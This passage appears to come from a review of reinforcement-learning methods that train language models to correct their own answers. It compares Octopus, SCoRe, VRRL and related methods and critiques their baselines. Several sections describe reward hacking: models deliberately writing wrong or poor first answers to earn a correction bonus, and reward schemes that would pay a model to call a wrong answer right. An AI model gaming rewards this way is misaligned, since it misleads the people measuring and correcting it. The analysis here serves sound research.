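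| Model | From the question | After a wrong beginning | After a right beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on wrong beginnings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

After training, the model lost 6.5 points from a wrong beginning, down from 12.0. But it also gained less from a right beginning, so it seems to have become more likely to depart from its earlier reasoning, whether right or wrong.

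The stored failures also went out of date. Accuracy stopped rising after 600 steps of training on them. When Kim and colleagues collected new failures from the trained model and continued training, average accuracy rose by another half point, to 45.0%.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, took the mistakes from a weaker model instead. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote wrong solutions to MATH problems, and Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to continue from their beginnings. The training program sets the length of the beginning separately for each problem. If a is the share of 16 rollouts that recover, the fraction of the wrong solution shown to the model changes by

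$$0.2\,(a - 0.75)$$

within limits of 0 and 0.5. If all 16 recover, the model sees another 5% of the wrong solution the next time. If only half recover, it sees 5% less. This keeps most problems difficult enough to produce both successes and failures.

In one example, the problem is to sum all possible enrolments between 150 and 200 that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 6. The weak model places 103 between 150 and 200, then lists only 193 and 199 as possible values. The trained model restarts the enumeration, finds all nine values and gets the right total, 1,575.

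The method raised average accuracy over five tests from GRPO's 39.6% to 42.2% for the smaller model and from 43.0% to 44.9% for the larger one. When the beginnings came from the weak model's correct solutions, accuracy fell to 36.6% and 39.6%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from learning to recover from errors, not simply from continuing another model's text.

The comparison of different beginnings complicates that conclusion. With the smaller model, beginnings of random tokens gave an average of 40.5%, almost the same as the 40.7% from wrong solutions the model had written before training. Random tokens contain no reasoning error to find, so some of the benefit probably comes from learning to ignore distracting text. The model's own mistakes disrupted its answers most at first, but it soon learned to recover from them, while the weak model's mistakes remained difficult for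 longer.

The method also made responses longer, averaging 1,843 tokens during training compared with 974 under GRPO, so longer reasoning may account for part of the gain. None of the five main test scores measures how often the model corrects a complete but incorrect answer.

### Finding a better answer through feedback

If the model fails every attempt, it may need new information. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), that information comes from the task's environment. The model makes a first attempt and receives a reward and written feedback. If the attempt scores too low, the model writes a reflection on what to change, then tries again with the reflection in its prompt. Reinforcement learning trains the model on the first attempt, the reflection and the second attempt, and the reflection gets the same reward as the second attempt. A memory stores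 reflections that worked, so the model can reuse them on later tasks.

A final step trains the model to produce successful second attempts from the original task alone, without the reflection. This text is off-policy, much as a splice is, because the model wrote it in a different context. Shi and colleagues note that this can destabilise training, so they use clipping and a KL penalty to limit the problem.

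They tested the method on two puzzles and a question-answering task. In FrozenLake, the model has to cross a grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it has to push boxes onto targets. It isn't told the rules of either puzzle and has to work them out from what happens. In HotpotQA, the question-answering task, it has to search for facts and combine them. To keep the computation similar, ordinary reinforcement learning used ten rollouts per task, and the new method used five for each of its two attempts. The table shows the final average reward, which can't exceed 1.

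| Model and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Full method | Without memory | Without written reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

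The largest gain came on Sokoban, where Qwen3-4B almost never succeeded with ordinary training. In the version without written reflection, the model still saw its first attempt, the feedback and a general instruction to improve. This raised its reward from 0.06 to 0.59, about two thirds of the full gain. Most of the benefit on Sokoban therefore came from second attempts informed by feedback and from training on those that succeeded. On FrozenLake, however, the same version did worse than ordinary training, so a second attempt without reflection isn't always a good use of rollouts.

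Memory helped less consistently. It made no difference to Qwen3-4B on two of the three tasks, and Olmo3-7B did slightly better on Sokoban without it. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model that reflects poorly may store bad advice and keep reusing it.

Octopus trains a model to write a second answer without being told that the first was wrong. Experiential Reinforcement Learning uses corrections only during training, and the trained model answers once, with no feedback or reflection. Its test scores therefore measure how well the model has absorbed the results of earlier corrections, and they can rise even if the model never learns to correct an answer on its own.

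## Which parts of an attempt should training update?

Octopus makes corrections common in training by joining wrong first answers to right second ones. But when one reward covers a whole response, each of these examples also makes the wrong first answer more likely. Several groups deal with this through response masking, which leaves part of a response out of the training update.

### What a mask does

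A mask gives every token a number, m_t, which is 1 if training should update the token and 0 if it shouldn't. The update then follows

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t m_t\,\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where x is the problem, y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is the text before it and Â is the advantage of the response. A token with m_t = 0 adds nothing to the sum, but it is still part of the text that later tokens depend on. With the first answer masked, the model learns what to write after that answer without learning to write the answer itself.

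Masking is already standard when training agents, whose rollouts mix the model's own text with search results and tool outputs. *What Broke & Why* advises masking everything the model didn't write, because otherwise the update would reward or penalise the model for text that came from a search engine. Masking a first answer is less clearly right, because the model wrote it and a correct first answer is worth reinforcing.

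A mask also doesn't keep the first answer fixed, because the same network produces both answers and an update to the second can change the first. When Kumar and colleagues updated only the second answer in their two-turn experiment, first answers improved anyway, and the model still stopped correcting itself.

### Where the two answers conflict

Suppose a group contains both right and wrong final answers, and the reward depends only on the final answer. Updating the whole response then affects the first answer as follows.

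| First answer, second answer | Effect on the first answer | Desirable? |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | More likely | Yes |
| Wrong, right | More likely | No, it reinforces an error |
| Right, wrong | Less likely | No, it discourages a right answer |
| Wrong, wrong | Less likely | Yes |

The training signal conflicts only when an answer changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. These changes are so rare in ordinary rollouts that the conflict hardly matters, but splicing makes them common. In the earlier example of an Octopus training group, 7 of the 16 responses included such a change.

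In that example, three wrong first answers led to a right second answer, with an advantage of +1.28 each, and four led to a wrong one, with −0.72 each, for a total of about +0.97. Of the right first answers, five had an advantage of +0.78 and four had −1.22, for a total of about −0.97. Training on whole responses would therefore push the model towards wrong first answers, even though none of the eight original rollouts contained a correction.

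The shaped reward is partly responsible for this problem. With a plain reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer, the same 16 responses would have advantages of +1 and −1, which would total +1 for right first answers and −1 for wrong ones. The update would then favor right first answers overall, though much more weakly than without the conflicting examples.

### The two stages of Octopus

Ding and colleagues separate the two skills by training in two stages. In stage one, they mask the first answer and update the model only on the second. They also add a KL penalty that keeps the model's first answers close to those of a reference model:

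$$J_{\text{stage I}} = J_{\text{GSPO}} - \mathbb{E}_{o_1}\left[KL(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

GSPO's importance ratio covers only the second answer:

$$s_i(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_2 \mid x, o_1, \text{marker})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_2 \mid x, o_1, \text{marker})}$$

Here o₁ and o₂ are the two answers. If the ratio covered the whole response, a change in the probability of the first answer could affect how strongly training updates the second, or whether clipping blocks that update.

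During stage one, the second answer gradually became more accurate than the first. Ding and colleagues measured this gap on the model's own rollouts, not on spliced ones, so it isn't a by-product of choosing which answers to join. In an earlier run with the plain reward and no mask, the two accuracies stayed nearly identical. But stage one also differs from that run in its reward, KL penalty and spliced examples, so the gap can't be attributed to the mask alone.

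The KL penalty also makes the gap between the two answers harder to interpret. It holds the first answer near its starting quality, so if the model simply gets better at solving problems, the improvement will appear mostly in the second answer. The gap could therefore grow even if the model doesn't use its first answer at all.

Stage two removes the KL penalty and lets first answers improve. It updates the first answer only if both answers are right or both are wrong, and otherwise keeps it masked. In the example group, nine responses would update both answers and seven only the second. Right first answers then have a total advantage of about +3.9 and wrong ones about −2.9, so training makes right first answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

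Octopus averaged 71.7 over seven tests with the full method and 69.8 without stage one. Removing stage one lowered the score on every test, by 0.9 points on MathVista and by as much as 4.5 on WeMath, another set of visual maths questions. Ordinary GSPO with 16 fresh rollouts, a simpler alternative, averaged 70.7, so Octopus beats it only when stage one is included.

The ablation tests whether a separate first stage is useful. It doesn't test masking, because the version without stage one still masks first answers in conflicting examples. A version that trained on every first answer in stage two would test the selective mask directly, but Ding and colleagues don't report one.

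### Why faking an error stops paying

When Ding and colleagues trained the model on whole responses with a shaped reward, it learned to give wrong first answers because correcting them earned extra reward. Stage one uses the same reward, but the mask keeps the extra reward for a correction from reinforcing the tokens that made the mistake. Training on a faked error and its correction therefore makes the correction more likely after that error without making the error itself more likely.

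The shaped reward also gives a right second answer one point more than a wrong one, whether or not the first answer was right. The incentive to correct a wrong first answer is therefore as strong as the incentive to keep a right one.

The mask can't stop first answers from getting worse as a side effect of training the second. The KL penalty covers that risk.

In stage two, first answers count again, so the incentive could return. Balancing the training group mostly prevents this. If 8 of the 16 responses end right and 8 wrong, the average shaped reward lies between 0.25 and 0.50. A response with two right answers earns 0.75, which is always above that average, and one with two wrong answers earns 0, which is always below it. The update therefore favours right first answers over wrong ones.

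On easy problems, stage two can still discourage correct first answers. If all eight rollouts end with the right answer, the program has no wrong endings to add and can't balance the group. Suppose one of the eight began with a wrong answer. Its reward is 1.00 and the others earn 0.75, so the responses that were right from the start fall below average, and stage two makes their first answers less likely. This assumes that stage two keeps the shaped reward, as its description implies. Switching to a plain final-answer reward in stage two would fix this.

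### Masking compared with SCoRe's KL penalty

SCoRe, the two-turn method of Kumar and colleagues, also begins by training the second answer, while a KL penalty keeps the first from changing much. A mask controls which tokens receive credit for the reward, whereas a KL penalty limits how far the model's answers can drift, whatever the cause.

With a mask alone, the first answer can still change through the shared network, which can be enough for behaviour collapse. Without a mask, the first answer would still receive credit for a later correction, and a KL penalty would only limit how far the model could exploit this.

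SCoRe's first stage effectively has both protections, because the first answer gets no credit for later rewards. The first stage of Octopus applies the same idea to two answers within one response.

The methods differ more in their second stages. SCoRe gives each first answer its own reward, so it can learn from all four outcomes. Octopus uses one advantage for the whole response, so it has to leave the first answer out of the update when the answer changes between right and wrong. Training therefore never discourages a wrong first answer that the model then corrects, or rewards a right one that the model then spoils. Training already checks whether each first answer is right, so it could score the two answers separately, but Ding and colleagues don't test this.

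### A direct comparison on chart code

The clearest comparison of masked and unmasked training comes from MM-ReCoder, the model that writes code to reproduce a chart and then revises the code after seeing the result. Tang and colleagues trained versions of the model that differed in which turns the training updated. The scores in the table measure similarity to the original chart, out of 100. The last three columns show how often the second attempt improved the chart, made it worse, or repeated the first attempt's code.

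| Training | First score | Second score | Improved | Made worse | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both turns | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| Both turns, with a bonus for improvement | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Second turn only | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Second turn only, then both | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |

When Tang and colleagues trained the model on both turns, it repeated its code for nearly half the charts. They explain that early in training, revising a chart that already rendered tended to make it worse, so the model could raise its expected reward by leaving the code unchanged. Kumar and colleagues' model had been in a similar situation.

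With the bonus, the model appeared to improve 87.5% of its charts, but only because it had learned to write extremely poor first versions. Only 64.5% of these ran, compared with 91.8% without the bonus. The bonus was worth just a tenth of a point, so a small weight doesn't make such a reward safe when both turns share the credit.

Updating only the second turn quadrupled the share of charts that improved, but it also tripled the share that got worse. The model changed its code much more often, but its changes were only somewhat more likely to help. Most of this increase in changes remained after a later stage that trained both turns, and the resulting version scored highest of the four. The extra stage of training may explain some of its lead.

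The second stage can also undo the benefit. In a fifth version, the second stage included the bonus and a reward for the first turn, and the model repeated its code for 81.1% of the charts.

Besides using a mask, this experiment has all the revisions in a group share one first version and gives the model feedback on its code. These differences from SCoRe may explain why training only the second turn worked here without a strong KL penalty, which SCoRe needed.

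### Other parts to mask

Excluding all first answers from training, to keep wrong ones from influencing the model, can leave its first answers less accurate. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) trains a model with two loss terms, one for generating answers and one for revising them. With only the revision term, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached a correction rate of 12.1%, but its first answers were substantially less accurate than with both terms. With only the generation term, the correction rate was 7.2%. With both, it was 15.0%, so for this model, learning to answer and learning to revise supported each other.

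The stages can also go in the opposite order. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) train a model to write an answer, judge whether it is right, and revise it only if the verdict is "wrong". The first stage of reinforcement learning masks the revision and updates only the answer and the verdict, and the second updates all three. They reason that a revision is useful only if the model can tell when it needs one.

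For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first stage raised the accuracy of these verdicts on maths problems from 71.7% to 87.1%. Average accuracy over eight tests was 39.2% after supervised training, 43.9% after the first stage and 48.0% after the second, compared with 46.6% for ordinary GRPO. Training in stages also beat training everything at once, but the model trained all at once was rewarded only for its final answer, so the two methods differed in reward as well as in mask.

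Their second stage trains on wrong first answers even when the model repairs them, so it has the conflict that Octopus avoids, but its reward makes this less dangerous. Excluding the format reward, a right answer left unchanged earns 1.0, a repaired answer earns 0.9, and a failed repair earns −0.3. Revising a right answer earns 0.5 if it stays right and −0.5 if it becomes wrong. A model that can answer correctly the first time therefore loses 0.1 points if it gives a wrong answer and then repairs it.

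An unwelcome side effect of the same numbers is that the second stage no longer rewards accurate verdicts. A wrong answer that the model doesn't revise earns 0, so attempting a repair raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 25% chance of success. On a problem that the model can't fix, it would score higher by declaring its wrong answer right.

Han and colleagues use a mask in supervised training too. When an example begins with a wrong answer, they exclude that answer from the loss and train only on the critique and the revision. Without this mask, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on every test.

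*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much narrower mask. During ordinary GRPO training, it collects wrong answers to problems that the model solves between a third and two thirds of the time. Every five training steps, the model analyses what went wrong in some of these answers and writes a corrected solution for each. The reward depends on the corrected solution, but the update covers only the analysis, so the model learns which diagnoses lead to successful corrections.

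During training, the share of stored errors repaired rose from 8.4% to a peak of 19.0% for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 15.2% to 31.9% for one with 7 billion. Average accuracy on five maths tests was 2.3 points higher than with GRPO for the smaller model and 1.4 points higher for the larger one. However, the prompt labels the model's earlier answer as wrong, so the repair rates don't show whether the model would detect these errors unprompted.

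### Showing the model its own guess

All these methods divide an attempt into a few fixed parts, but an agent may need several guesses, and the useful correction could come at any of them. *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Yin and Durrett, July 2026) introduced VRRL, which masks a random number of turns at the start of each rollout.

They tested it on two tasks where a program can draw the model's guess on the image. In the visual grounding task, the model gives the pixel coordinates of an item in a table or chart. The program puts a red dot there and returns a 200 × 200 pixel crop around it. In the navigation task, the model proposes the shortest route through a maze with holes and walls, and the program draws the route in red. The model can then revise its guess or stop.

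This feedback provides the new visual information that a model needs when it has misread an image, but it doesn't indicate whether the guess is right, so the model still has to judge that. Prompting alone achieved little. When Tang, Yin and Durrett asked untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to reflect on its guesses in small tables, it repeated an earlier guess in 77.3% of its responses.

Training starts with supervised examples, some of which contain a planted wrong guess followed by corrections. The loss excludes the planted guess, as in the method of Han and colleagues. Reinforcement learning then adds two techniques and a reward for improving on earlier guesses.

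The first technique is random turn masking. For a rollout τ with T turns, the program picks a starting turn k at random and updates the model only from there to the end:

$$\nabla J_{\text{RTM}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\,k}\left[\sum_{t=k}^{T} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right], \qquad k \text{ uniform on } \{1, \dots, T\}$$

Here a_t is the model's action at turn t, and s_t is everything it has seen up to then. The update includes turn t when k ≤ t, which happens with probability t/T, so on average random turn masking multiplies each turn's update by t/T. In a rollout with two guesses and a decision to stop, the first guess gets a third of the usual weight, the second two thirds, and the decision full weight. Applying these weights directly would give the same average update with less randomness.

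Unlike the selective mask in Octopus, random turn masking doesn't depend on whether a guess was right. It reduces but doesn't eliminate the credit a wrong first guess gets for a later correction, and it also reduces the credit a right first guess gets.

The second technique, buffered roll-in, provides wrong guesses to learn from as the model improves and makes fewer of them. When a rollout ends with a wrong answer, the program deletes the decision to stop and stores the rest. In about a third of training cases, the model starts from one of these stored attempts instead of a new question. It writes eight continuations, and GRPO trains the model only on those.

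The store holds 500 attempts and discards the oldest first, so that the mistakes stay close to those the current model makes. Tang, Yin and Durrett also require 30% of the stored attempts to end with a right guess. If every stored attempt needed fixing, the model could learn never to stop after its first guess.

### A reward for getting closer

The third component gives partial credit to a wrong final answer if it improves on earlier guesses. For a guess that is d pixels from the target, the grounding task uses a closeness score:

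$$\phi(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-d^2/80^2} + e^{-d^2/200^2}\right)$$

Moving a guess from 200 pixels away to 60 raises its score from 0.18 to 0.74, even though only guesses within 40 pixels count as correct. Tang, Yin and Durrett first tried rewarding only the closeness of the final guess. The model then improved its first guess and stopped reflecting, which is another case of behaviour collapse.

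Rewarding improvement could encourage bad first guesses. In the grounding task, any correct final answer earns 1, so the model gains nothing by deliberately getting the first guess wrong. In the maze task, the formula gives the model a small incentive to do so. A route that is right the first time earns 1, but one that is wrong from the first step and then corrected earns about 1.05 with the settings for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 1.07 with those for Qwen3-VL-4B. The model could learn to exploit this because random turn masking still gives the first guess some credit.

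The results show at most a faint sign of it. On mazes of the sizes used in training, the 3-billion-parameter model's first routes were right 81.1% of the time after supervised training and 77.9% after VRRL, but giving the first turn less weight could also explain this drop. The 4-billion-parameter model's first routes became slightly more accurate.

### Results on unfamiliar mazes and charts

Both models trained on mazes with grids up to 5 × 5, and the table shows their accuracy on 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 mazes. The paper reports the final accuracy and the gain from reflection, and subtracting the gain from the final accuracy gives the accuracy of the first route. The number of turns includes the decision to stop, so 2.00 means the model never revised its route.

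| Model and training | First route | Gain from reflection | Final accuracy | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, supervised only | 23.1% | +2.8 | 25.9% | 3.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ordinary GRPO | 26.0% | 0 | 26.0% | 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VRRL | 25.6% | +13.6 | 39.2% | 3.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, supervised only | 29.8% | +11.0 | 40.8% | 4.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ordinary GRPO | 36.0% | 0 | 36.0% | 2.00 |
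| Qwen3-VL-4B, VRRL | 29.2% | +23.0 | 52.2% | 4.64 |

Ordinary GRPO eliminated reflection in both models. The larger model's first routes improved by 6.2 points, but it lost the 11.0 points it had been gaining from revisions, so it did worse overall. VRRL kept the number of turns about the same as after supervised training and made those turns far more useful. Its first routes were no better than GRPO's, so its entire advantage on these mazes came from revising them.

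The gains on visual grounding were smaller. The models were trained to find row and column headers in small tables, then tested on larger tables, questions about individual cells, bar charts and scatter plots. On these unfamiliar tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 45.7% accuracy with VRRL and 40.0% with ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 78.4% with VRRL and 73.2% with GRPO.

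One of the four unfamiliar tasks, larger tables, was not entirely unfamiliar, because Tang, Yin and Durrett chose which saved version of each model to test by its accuracy on 200 separate examples of that task. They did this for every method, so it doesn't clearly favour VRRL. Without the larger tables, VRRL's lead is 4.2 points for the smaller model and 7.6 for the larger one.

### Which components helped

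The ordinary GRPO runs had no reward for improvement, so the comparisons above don't isolate the effect of masking. The ablations with the 3-billion-parameter model come closer to isolating it. The table shows average accuracy on the unfamiliar versions of each task.

| Training | Visual grounding | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 40.0% | 26.0% |
| With random turn masking | 37.5% | 28.6% |
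| With buffered roll-in | 42.6% | 27.6% |
| With both | 43.4% | 32.8% |
| With the improvement reward only | 42.7% | 30.8% |
| With all three (VRRL) | 45.7% | 39.2% |

Used alone, random turn masking lowered accuracy on visual grounding by 2.5 points, and by 8.1 points on larger tables. A likely reason is that it weakens the training of the first guess without supplying more mistakes to recover from.

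With buffered roll-in alone, the grounding model almost always stopped after one guess. Its accuracy on larger tables fell from 78.6% to 63.2%, but its average over the four tasks rose because its single guesses were better on cells and bar charts. It beat the full method on those two tasks by 5.8 and 10.4 points. Higher accuracy on an unfamiliar task therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned to correct itself.

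Using the two techniques together restored reflection and worked better than using either alone. Adding both to the improvement reward raised accuracy by 3.0 points on visual grounding and 8.4 points on mazes. These gains are a fairer estimate of the techniques' contribution than VRRL's full lead over GRPO, which was 5.7 and 13.2 points.

Tang, Yin and Durrett acknowledge that their method needs a program that can draw the model's guess on the image. Drawing a coordinate or a route is easy, but there is no obvious way to draw the answer to an open-ended question about a photograph. They also trained only Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters, so larger models and other model families might respond differently.

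## Do trained models correct errors or only answer better?

A model's final accuracy can rise after correction training because it fixes more of its mistakes, gives better first answers, or uses more computation on each question. The final score alone can't distinguish these explanations. The evidence of correction is unusually clear for VRRL, from Tang and colleagues, because its entire lead over ordinary training on unfamiliar mazes came from revised routes. The evidence for Octopus and SCoRe is harder to interpret.

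### What a claim of learned correction has to show

The second answers must be more accurate than the first. By the identity in the first section, this happens exactly when repairs outnumber losses, so the two conditions are one test. The separate shares of repairs and losses still show whether training taught the model to fix wrong answers or mostly to leave right ones alone. First answers must also stay about as accurate as those of a model trained to answer once. Otherwise, a model could pass by giving wrong first answers to questions it could have answered correctly.

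The gain must also exceed what the same computation would achieve if used for a longer single answer, a majority vote or another alternative. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Small code-writing models got up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python tasks. In one condition, the model was given its failed program and the test results. In another, it started again from the original question.

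The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of the tasks at first. It reached 74.9% with blind retries and 68.8% when it could see its failed programs and the test results, and the blind retries used less than half as many tokens. The 12.2-point gain with feedback is therefore not enough to show self-repair. Models that saw their previous program wrote almost the same one again in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries. At 7 billion parameters, the two conditions performed about equally well. These models had outside feedback and no training in correction, so the result doesn't transfer directly to Octopus or SCoRe, but tests of those methods also need a matched baseline.

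### Octopus against ordinary reinforcement learning

Ding and colleagues compared Octopus with several other methods on the same starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The strongest alternative was GSPO with 16 fresh rollouts per problem.

| Test | Questions | GSPO, 16 rollouts | Octopus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 1,000 | 81.0 | 82.1 | +1.1 |
| MathVerse | 3,940 | 68.4 | 68.5 | +0.1 |
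| WeMath | 1,740 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 0.0 |
| HallusionBench | 951 | 62.5 | 64.2 | +1.7 |
| MMStar | 1,500 | 72.7 | 75.2 | +2.5 |
| MMMU | 900 | 70.8 | 72.4 | +1.6 |
| CharXiv | 1,000 | 55.3 | 55.7 | +0.4 |
| Average | | 70.7 | 71.7 | +1.0 |

Octopus also beat Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the official reasoning version of the model, which averaged 70.5. Octopus's lead over GSPO comes mostly from the general tests HallusionBench, MMStar and MMMU. The two methods score nearly the same on the three maths tests.

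Chance could explain a one-point lead. Ding and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no error bars. If we treat each score as a simple percentage of questions answered correctly, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is roughly 0.7 points. The true sampling error is probably somewhat smaller, because both models answered the same questions, but this calculation leaves out the variation between training runs. That variation can be large. Yoo and colleagues saw a standard deviation of 2.25 points between repeated runs of one replay method, though on a different model and different tests.

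The saving in training time is clearer. Each step took 0.72 times as long as a GSPO step with 16 rollouts, almost entirely because generating half as many responses took 345 seconds instead of 689. However, Ding and colleagues timed only the first ten steps, and response lengths change during training. The ratio also excludes the time spent on the cold start and on generating its examples.

On MathVista, Octopus used an average of 1,063 tokens at test time for its two answers together, about as many as the 1,041 GSPO used for its single answer. Training had evidently made each of Octopus's answers much shorter. Octopus also scored slightly higher than GSPO, by 11 questions out of 1,000. Ding and colleagues compare response lengths with the baselines only on MathVista.

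### What the baseline didn't get

GSPO started from the original model, whereas Octopus started with a cold start that used second answers from a larger model that was given the answer key. The cold start alone added little to the average, but it may have contributed more to the final result because it also changed the starting point for reinforcement learning.

A fairer baseline would be GSPO with 16 fresh rollouts, starting from the same cold-start model. Ding and colleagues ran GSPO from that model in their reward experiment but don't report its scores on the seven tests.

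Octopus's other results suggest that much of the gain comes from having more training examples per problem. Without augmentation, the model averaged 67.4, close to the 66.6 for GSPO with eight rollouts. Augmentation added 4.3 points, while GSPO gained 4.1 from doubling its fresh rollouts. Octopus therefore seems to benefit about as much from recombined answers as GSPO does from new ones, with less compute, which is useful even if the model never learns to correct itself. Without stage one, which is meant to teach correction separately, Octopus scored 69.8, below the 70.7 for GSPO with sixteen rollouts.

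### Before and after the correction marker

The comparison with GSPO measures only final answers, so it can't show what the second answer adds. On MMStar, Ding and colleagues found that Octopus's answers after the marker were more accurate than those before it, so the model passes the first test, at least on this benchmark. They don't report separately how often the trained model fixed a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one.

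Ding and colleagues also appended the marker again after the second answer to force further rounds of correction. Accuracy kept rising, although the model had trained with only one round. They don't compare this with the natural alternative of using the extra tokens to generate separate answers and taking a majority vote.

Another result concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k separate responses is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

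$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, so it can have a high pass@32 even if it solves problems only occasionally. On MMStar, Octopus led GSPO by 2.5 points on pass@1 and by 4.6 on pass@32. Ding and colleagues conclude that learned self-correction extends the range of problems the model can solve.

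A simpler explanation is that Octopus gives more varied answers, since its cold start was chosen to preserve variety. MMStar's questions are multiple-choice, so a model that varies its answers will sometimes pick the right option by luck. Computing pass@k from the first answers alone would help test whether correction is responsible. If Octopus still widened its lead over GSPO, the second answers couldn't be the reason.

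Octopus also improved on questions without images. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, and the 2024 AIME, it beat the baselines, which did no better than the starting model and sometimes did worse. The AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. The results suggest that Octopus learned something that isn't specific to images, but it could just as easily have learned to solve problems better as to check its answers better.

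### Correcting an answer or solving the problem again

The main doubt about Octopus is whether its second answer responds to the first at all. A spliced second answer wasn't written as a reply to the first, and it gets no extra reward for identifying the first answer's mistake. A complete solution that ignores the earlier attempt can be spliced after any first answer, unlike a targeted correction, which fits only one. The prompt also encourages the model to ignore its first answer by telling it to write its new reasoning and answer "from scratch".

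The model could still learn real diagnosis from this training, since half of each group consists of original responses, in which the second answer did follow the first answer it is paired with. But the model could also do well without learning to diagnose errors.

This matters for more than terminology. If second answers are better only because the model writes better solutions in that position, the first answer is wasted, and the model could skip it and save about half its tokens. Let s be the accuracy of a second answer written without any first answer to read. The gain then splits into two parts:

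$$\text{Acc}_2 - \text{Acc}_1 = (\text{Acc}_2 - s) + (s - \text{Acc}_1)$$

Only the first part, which measures what the model gains from its earlier answer, is evidence of correction. The second part measures how much better the model solves problems in the second position.

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, used this kind of control in a setting where one model reviews another's draft. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Gemini Flash Lite's drafts were right 61.6% of the time, and GPT-5-mini's revisions were right 79.3% of the time. GPT-5-mini scored 76.3% with no draft and 74.7% when it reviewed a placeholder that had the form of a draft but no content, so most of the gain came from a stronger model solving the questions itself. The real drafts added 4.5 points over the placeholder, a difference that was not statistically significant.

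The results were different on programming problems. An empty program to fill in helped the stronger reviewer a great deal, and the weaker model's real draft was worse than the empty one. When Ning and colleagues swapped the roles, the stronger model's drafts helped the weaker reviewer on most of the tests. A draft can therefore contain useful information, but an improved final answer doesn't prove that the draft did.

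The same controls would be easy to run on Octopus. Researchers could put the marker directly after the question, or replace the first answer with a placeholder, and see whether accuracy falls. They could also give the model right and wrong first answers to the same problem. A model that only solves the problem again, without using the first answer, would succeed equally often in both cases. Ding and colleagues report none of these tests.

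In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on models not specially trained to correct themselves. In ten paired runs, five models either reviewed their first answers or answered again without seeing them. The tasks included 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning and 250 questions about the timing of events. Eight of the ten comparisons showed no significant difference. The other two were both with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewing lowered its score by 2.0 points on the first task and raised it by 1.8 on the second, although Tao and colleagues report no significant improvement. Newer models did no better in a simpler test that didn't include answering again as a control. GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 84.2% to 83.1% after review.

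The models may have used their first answers even though accuracy was equal. On the mathematical questions, they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that the models detect errors. But solving the questions again would also produce some of this pattern, because a model answers more consistently when a problem is easy for it.

### Evidence that Octopus uses its first answer

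Two published examples bear on this question. In one, the model must count the years in which a value on a chart was above 4%. In its first answer, it reads the 2010 value as 4.1% but writes that this isn't over 4. A quick recount in the same answer doesn't catch the error, and the model answers 5. After the marker, it rechecks every year, includes 2010, and answers 6. It then adds, "I previously missed this in my initial count."

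The model corrected its answer by solving the whole problem again, and commented on the earlier answer only afterwards. The comment is accurate, though, and the model can't have copied the habit from its cold start, where the larger model was instructed not to mention the earlier answer.

The other example is stronger evidence. Asked for the lowest yard line visible on a football field, the model first reports seeing a "1". After the marker, it lists 30, 40, 50 and 60, states that the "1" is not visible, and answers 30. A fresh solution would be unlikely to mention a "1" that isn't there, so the model was probably responding to its earlier report. However, Ding and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate successful correction, so they show that such responses occur but not how often. Reflective language alone is also weak evidence of correction. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o flag responses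 in which vision-language models backtracked or checked their work, and concluded that this behaviour brought no measurable gain in accuracy.

The model scored 71.7 when trained on selected pairs and 68.6 when trained on random ones, so the choice of training pairs affects the result. But this doesn't show whether the model learned to correct errors, because both versions use spliced answers, and either could teach it to solve the problem again.

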